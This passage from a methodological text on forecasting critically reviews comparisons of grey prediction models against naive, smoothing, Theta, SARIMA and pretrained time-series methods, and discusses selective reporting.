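The early and late figures in the series may not measure the same thing either. The published figures imply growth of 19.5% a year from 2018 to 2024, and some of that could come from wider coverage. China Daily's *China's unconventional water consumption to top 9b cubic meters* (2019) listed recycled water, desalinated seawater, rain and floodwater as unconventional sources. A national standard announced in November 2026 also covers mine water and brackish water. Xinhua's *规范非常规水利用量统计 相关标准发布* (2026) describes the standard as the first to define the statistical scope of each source. The standard takes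 effect in May 2027, and a planner who extends the series beyond that date should first check whether the new rules have shifted its level.

### A checklist for judging a grey forecast

- Find out which years the author fitted and which years the reported error covers. If they are the same, the error measures fit, and so do C and P.
- Check whether the average includes the first observation, which the standard model always matches exactly.
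- Recalculate one fitted value from the data. This takes a few minutes and catches one-year shifts like the one in the green GDP table.
- Work out the naive and drift forecasts from the same data. If the grey model doesn't beat them on the held-out years, use the simpler forecast.
- Count the forecast origins. With only one, look for anything unusual in the last year or two before it.
- Look for the error at the horizon you need, since a good record one year ahead says little about year five.
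- Ask when the author chose the window and any tuned constants. If it was after seeing the holdout results, expect larger errors on new data.
- Make sure that the definition of the series stayed the same throughout, including the years being forecast.

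## What comparisons with other forecasting methods have found

The water supply figures test GM(1,1) on only one series. Judging the method in general requires testing it on many series against methods that had a fair chance of being more accurate. Besides the naive forecast, the most informative of these is exponential regression, because it shows whether accumulation improves the forecast. None of the comparisons below lists exponential regression among the methods tested, so where a grey model did better, the reason may be only its exponential curve.

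### Compound growth against straight lines

*On the fit and forecasting performance of grey prediction models for China's labor formation* (2013) compares out-of-sample forecasts of the number and quality of workers in China. GM(1,1) and its rolling version were more accurate than "straightforward extrapolation", but a third grey model, FGM(1,1), was not. Scoring the models on held-out data makes this a better test than most in the grey literature. But it compared three grey models with only one other method, so if all four had been equally accurate, a grey model would still have had a three in four chance of ranking first. The study also assumed from the start that grey models handle uncertain and insufficient data better, which is what the comparison should have tested.

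In *Random simulation method for accuracy test of grey prediction model*, Ke (2013) compared GM(1,1) with linear regression on large random samples of artificial series and averaged the errors. GM(1,1) was more accurate on short series. The two methods did not differ significantly on series of more than 15 values with growth rates of up to 10%. Ke also found that the growth rate affected the accuracy of GM(1,1) more than the length of the series did, and judged grey models usable at growth rates of up to 50% on short series and 20% on long ones.

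These results are for modelling error, which measures fit. If the first value counts as a perfect fit, GM(1,1) has a built-in advantage on this measure. With five values, its average fitting error would be more than a quarter smaller than a straight line's, even if both curves described the data equally well. With 16 values, the gap would be only about 7%. If Ke counted the first value, this alone could produce an advantage that shrinks as the series gets longer.

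A comparison of fits can also be too easy when the series changes so slowly that every method fits it closely. *Prediction of population aging trend and analysis of influencing factors* compares a fractional grey model with double exponential smoothing, which extends a straight-line trend, and a logistic curve. It uses the yearly population of Jiangsu, a Chinese province. The grey and smoothing values for 2011 to 2015 are within 0.15% of the actual figures, and the logistic values for 2011 to 2014 are within 0.2%. But the population grew by less than 1% a year, so using the previous year's figure as the forecast would have given errors of only 0.4 to 0.9%.

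### Forty-three feed prices

The largest of these comparisons on real data covers the Turkish feed market. For *Price Forecasting of Feed Raw Materials Used in Dairy Farming*, Kılınç Yılmaz, Şahin and Oruç (2024) collected monthly prices of 43 materials, such as wheat, soy and clover, from January 2021 to June 2023. They describe fitting eleven methods (four grey models, four forms of exponential smoothing and three regressions) to the first 20 months and scoring them on the last ten.

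The discrete model DGM(1,1) had the lowest average error and the lowest MAPE on 17 of the 43 materials. Simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts the same value for every future month, came second with eight. A grey model had the lowest MAPE on 22 materials and another method did on 21, which is a good result for grey models because they were only four of the eleven methods.

But several of the competing methods were weak. Two of the smoothing methods estimate a separate effect for each calendar month, but 20 months of data include September to December only once. Some of the regressions used cubic curves, which can produce very inaccurate forecasts when extended for ten months. None of the seven competing methods assumed constant percentage growth, although Turkey had high inflation and feed prices had risen several-fold. An exponential curve therefore had an obvious advantage, whether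 or not the forecaster fitted it using running totals.

Simple smoothing did better than its second place suggests. Its one constant is the weight given to the latest value, and the best weight was 0.999 for more than a dozen materials. At that weight, the method is practically the naive forecast, which repeats the latest value. It had the lowest MAPE for corn (5.2%) and oatmeal (7.4%), so no method beat repeating the August 2022 price for those two materials.

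A more serious doubt is whether Kılınç Yılmaz and colleagues fitted the grey models in their test to only the first 20 months. Their regression line for wheat rises from 1.2 to 6.0 over those months, and a grey model fitted to that line would grow by nearly 7% a month. The printed DGM(1,1) model for wheat grows by only 4.8% a month. Extending it gives exactly their published forecasts for August to December 2023, which they describe as based on all 30 months. The constants for barley follow the same pattern. So the printed constants probably come from all 30 months, although the text presents them as the ones used in the test. If so, the grey models had already used the ten prices they were supposed to predict, and the 17 wins partly measure fit rather than forecasting accuracy.

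Even a clean test would provide less evidence than 43 separate trials, because all the forecasts start from the same month and the same inflation pushed up most of the prices. A method that suited those ten months would have been the most accurate for many materials at once.

### Credit for the seasonal adjustment

*Applied Hybrid Grey Model to Forecast Seasonal Time Series* (Tseng, Yu and Tzeng, 2001) included a stronger competing method. It used the monthly output of Taiwan's machinery industry, which drops every January or February when factories close for the Chinese New Year. The models were fitted to the 36 months from 1994 to 1996 and tested on the 12 months of 1997. The paper also used a textbook series of monthly soft-drink sales.

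GM(1,1) forecasts can only rise or fall steadily, so they can't follow a yearly cycle. The proposed hybrid first divides each month's value by a seasonal index, which measures how far that month usually lies above or below the trend. It then fits GM(1,1) to the adjusted values. The main comparison was with SARIMA, the seasonal version of ARIMA.

| MAPE | Machinery, fit | Machinery, holdout | Soft drinks, fit | Soft drinks, holdout |
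|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 3.9% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 14.3% |
| GM(1,1), unadjusted | 5.9% | 6.5% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| GM(1,3) | 5.3% | 6.4% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Neural network | 2.9% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| GM(1,1), adjusted | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% |

The hybrid had the best fit on both series, but SARIMA was slightly more accurate on the machinery holdout. The hybrid was much more accurate on soft drinks, where SARIMA's errors were nearly all of similar size. This suggests that SARIMA's forecasts were wrong in the same direction month after month, which a different specification might have avoided.

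The hybrid's success came mostly from the seasonal adjustment, which was the only difference between the two GM(1,1) rows. On the adjusted machinery data, the grey curve grows by only 0.54% a month, and a straight line fitted to it over the 36 months stays within about 1% of it throughout 1997. A straight line fitted to the adjusted data would therefore probably have done about as well as the hybrid, but Tseng and colleagues tried only GM(1,1) on those data. They also left out the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier.

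Twelve months is a short holdout for ranking methods. A significance test found no clear difference between the hybrid and SARIMA on the machinery data, and Tseng and colleagues present this as a near-tie. But the same test also found no significant difference between the hybrid and unadjusted GM(1,1), whose holdout error was nearly twice as large, so the test result is weak evidence that the hybrid and SARIMA are equally good.

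The usual grades based on C and P did not reflect how accurately the three-variable model, GM(1,3), forecast the holdout data. The model received the worst grade on machinery, where its holdout error was 6.4%, and the second-best grade on soft drinks, where its error was 15.1%.

### An official method as the rival

Tang and Chou (2016), in *On the fit and forecasting performance of grey prediction models for projecting educational attainment*, tested three grey models against the method used by the US National Center for Education Statistics. That method combines exponential smoothing with multiple regression to project educational attainment. In the out-of-sample test, the rolling GM(1,1) model did best among the three grey versions and, in their words, "displays promise".

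This is probably the most relevant rival in any of the studies, since an official agency had reason to choose it carefully. The test was fair only if the rival got each new figure as early as the rolling model did, which the plain model in Li and colleagues' GDP test did not. One of Tang and Chou's measures, an F-test of equal variance, compares the spread of two methods' errors, so it can't detect when a method's forecasts are too high by the same amount every year. Tang and Chou acknowledge possible weaknesses in their measures and call for larger comparisons.

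### What the forecasting competitions showed

Forecasting researchers run large competitions to avoid relying on one author's choice of data. In the first M-competition (1982), Spyros Makridakis, Robert Winkler and seven colleagues compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 series, forecasting six to eighteen periods ahead. Experts in each method produced the forecasts, so no one could blame a poor result on careless use. Overall, complex methods were no more accurate than simple ones.

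Two later competitions included many yearly series. The M3, which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported in 2000, had 645, and the M4 of 2018 had 23,000. Entrants in both forecast these series one to six years ahead. The scores below are symmetric MAPEs, which divide each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

| Method | M3, yearly series | M4, yearly series |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 17.9% | 16.3% |
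| Straight-line trend (Holt's method) | 19.3% | 16.4% |
| Damped trend | 17.2% | 15.2% |
| Average of three smoothing methods | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| Theta | 16.9% | 14.6% |
| M4 winner | | 13.2% |

Holt's method estimates the latest level and trend and extends them in a straight line. In both competitions, it did worse than the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. Damping the trend, so that it gradually flattens, made the method better than the naive forecast. On typical yearly data, extending a recent trend without damping tends to overshoot. This is an indirect reason for caution about GM(1,1), because a growing exponential rises even faster than a straight line.

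Slawek Smyl's winning M4 entry combined exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once. The runner-up was a weighted average of standard methods. None of the six entries that relied on machine learning alone beat the plain average of three smoothing methods. Complex methods did better when they could learn from thousands of series, which a planner can't do with only five numbers.

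None of the 24 methods in the M3 competition was a grey model, and there seems to be no published test of GM(1,1) on the yearly series of either the M3 or the M4. Such a test would be easy to run, since the data are public. Each yearly series has at least 13 values before the holdout, so a researcher would keep only the last five of those and forecast the next three. Running GM(1,1), exponential regression, drift, damped trend and Theta on all 23,645 series would show how often five values are enough for a useful forecast, and whether accumulation makes any difference to accuracy.

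### Grey models in mainstream forecasting

*Forecasting: theory and practice* (2022), a survey by Fotios Petropoulos and about eighty colleagues, has sections on Theta and on logistic growth but none on grey models. This doesn't mean the contributors rejected grey models. Most grey research is in Chinese or in journals devoted to grey systems, and many of them may never have needed to consider it. Some grey research does appear in journals that other forecasters read, such as the paper by Tseng and colleagues in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

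Explicit assessments of grey models by mainstream forecasting researchers are hard to find. Gu, Evans and Cui object to the mathematics and statistics of GM(1,1), but none of the three tested it against standard methods on a large collection of series. Some users have looked critically at how their own fields apply the method. *A Review of Grey Prediction Method Applications in Information Research* (2020), by Zhang and Li of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library, summarises shortcomings in how information research uses it.

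Grey researchers have mostly answered criticism by changing the model, and even *On the Limitations of Univariate Grey Prediction Models* ends with a new model. Wei and Xie give a more substantial reply by explaining accumulation as integral matching, but they don't show that grey forecasts beat Theta or a damped trend. Naiming Xie's survey sorts grey models by the structure of their equations, which helps readers see how the models are related but not which forecast well.

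### Alternatives for a short yearly series

Every method assumes something about what happens after the last observation. With five values, that assumption matters more than the fitting. The table shows several simple assumptions applied to China's "other water supply" from 2011 to 2015.

| Method | What it assumes | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | The average yearly rise continues | 69.4 | 74.4 | 79.3 |
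| Damped trend | Each rise is 90% of the one before | 68.9 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| Theta | Half the fitted trend continues | 67.1 | 69.7 | 72.3 |
| Average of drift and GM(1,1) | The truth lies between a line and an exponential | 71.3 | 78.6 | 86.5 |
| Actual supply | | 70.85 | 81.20 | 86.40 |

A damped trend adds a shrinking amount each year. If L is the latest level, T the yearly trend and φ a number below 1, the forecast h years ahead is

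L + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × T

The table uses the last observation for L, the drift step of 4.925 for T and 0.9 for φ. The forecast then rises towards a ceiling of 64.5 + 9 × 4.925, or about 109. Standard software estimates five quantities for this method (two smoothing weights, two starting values and φ), so a forecaster with only five observations should fix φ in advance.

The Theta method splits the series into a straight line and a second series that exaggerates the departures from that line. It extends the line, forecasts the second series by simple exponential smoothing and averages the two. The forecast is a smoothed level plus half the line's slope for each year ahead. The line fitted to the water series rises by 5.226 a year. If the smoothing follows the latest value closely, as it should for a rising series, the forecast for 2016 is 64.5 + 2.613 = 67.1.

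Both cautious methods did badly here because the supply kept growing quickly. Theta's average error over the three years is 11.9%, compared with 4.5% for GM(1,1). In the forecasts from 2011, just after the sudden jump, Theta does better, with an error of 6.0% compared with 14.7% for GM(1,1). Halving the trend increases the error when growth continues but reduces it when the recent trend is misleading. The competition results suggest that this trade-off is usually worthwhile for yearly data.

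Averaging several forecasts helps when the forecaster can't tell which assumption is right. The absolute error of an average can never exceed the average of the separate absolute errors, and it is smaller whenever some forecasts are too high and others too low. For the water supply, the drift forecast was too low and the GM(1,1) forecast too high, so their average missed by only 1.3%, though it was lucky that the errors cancelled so closely. Averaging GM(1,1) with DGM(1,1) or exponential regression would barely reduce the error, because all three make nearly the same errors.

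### Borrowing from similar series

Related series can supply information that five values lack. Suppose a planner has five years of figures for each province. Growth estimates from such short series vary a lot by chance, so the planner can pull each province's estimate towards the average for all provinces:

adjusted growth = w × own growth + (1 − w) × average growth

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the province's own estimate, and τ is the spread of true growth rates between provinces. Suppose a province seems to be growing by 20% a year with a standard error of 6 points, while the average is 10% and the true spread is 3 points. The weight on the province's own estimate, w, is then 9 / (9 + 36) = 0.2, and the adjusted growth is 12%. A more precise estimate would stay closer to its original value.

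Statisticians call this borrowing strength. It assumes that the series are similar enough for their average to be relevant, so a province that has just opened a large desalination plant doesn't belong in the group unless the forecaster adjusts for the plant. The provincial figures also make it possible to estimate τ, which can't be estimated from the national series alone.

### Pretrained models and nineteen years of enrolments

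Pretrained time-series models take borrowing much further. A developer trains a neural network on a very large collection of series from many fields, and the network can then forecast a user's new series without further training. Because the user's few observations don't have to determine the network's millions of weights, this avoids the problem with the small network that Wei and Xie trained on the water supply data.

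*Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2026) tested ten pretrained models from Amazon (Chronos), Google (TimesFM) and Salesforce (Moirai) on the yearly number of new students at one university. The domestic and international series each had 19 values, from 2007 to 2025. Every method forecast one year ahead using only the earlier years. The table gives results for three of the pretrained models and the naive forecast.

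| MAPE, one year ahead | Domestic students | International students |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt-Tiny | 6.3% | 19.6% |
| Moirai-Small | 9.1% | 15.0% |
| TimesFM, 200 million weights | 7.2% | 21.3% |
| Naive | 6.7% | 20.0% |

On domestic enrolments, the best pretrained model had an average error of 358 students a year, against 372 for the naive forecast. It was the only one of the ten to beat the naive forecast on this measure. ARIMA had a MAPE of 8.9%. International enrolments were more volatile, and the best model's advantage there was larger, about 40 students a year.

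The most accurate model on each series was ordinary or poor on the other. Chronos-Bolt-Tiny, the best on domestic students, barely beat the naive forecast on international ones, and Moirai-Small, the best on international students, was well behind the naive forecast on domestic ones. An administrator choosing a model in advance couldn't have counted on either model's best result. Susnjak and Ranathunga conclude that pretrained models consistently outperform traditional methods, but their domestic results don't support that.

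The best-performing models were among the smallest, with 9 million and 14 million weights. Larger versions often did worse. TimesFM reads its input in blocks of 32 values. Even the full enrolment history fills little more than half a block, and five yearly values would fill less than a sixth. Developers may not have designed or tested their models for so little input.

Susnjak and Ranathunga also tried adding outside information. They used large language models to score how much pressure the university was under each year, based on institutional documents. Adding this score lowered Chronos-Bolt-Tiny's error for domestic students from 6.3% to 5.8%, but raised ARIMA's from 8.9% to 13.0%. The instructions restricted the language models to evidence from the year in question, but a model trained later may have seen data on how that year turned out, which a real forecaster would not have had. Adding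 Google search data didn't improve on the best result for international students, and raised Moirai-Small's error from 15.0% to 16.4%.

The study is a useful test of pretrained models on sparse yearly data, but it covers one university and few forecast origins, as its authors acknowledge. It didn't include a grey model, drift or exponential regression. A practical step for a planner with five values is to run a pretrained model alongside drift and a damped trend, and to treat a large disagreement between the forecasts as a sign that the trend is uncertain.

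### Selective reporting

Most of the grey prediction papers in the earlier chapters propose a new variant and report that it beats older ones. These results are weaker evidence than unbiased tests would be, because a researcher whose new model loses has little to publish and can try another series, another holdout period or a weaker model for comparison.

Suppose a new model and its rival are equally accurate, so each wins half the time. If researchers publish only the new model's wins, every published comparison will favour it. If each researcher can try three independent data sets, seven out of eight will find at least one win without falsifying anything. This problem affects every field where researchers propose forecasting methods, including machine learning, but the lack of common benchmarks that Naji describes makes it worse.

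Nobody seems to have counted the failed grey models that researchers never published, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some researchers do report unfavourable results. Tseng and colleagues reported that SARIMA beat their hybrid on the machinery holdout, and Kılınç Yılmaz and colleagues listed the best method for all 43 materials, including the 21 for which it was not a grey model. Such results deserve more weight than those of another paper in which the proposed model comes first.

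A reader can allow for selection by asking who chose the test and when. If the model's inventor chose the data, beating other methods on it is weak evidence, even with a proper holdout. The evidence would be much stronger if someone else had fixed the collection of series beforehand and every result were published, but nobody has yet tested grey models this way on short annual series.
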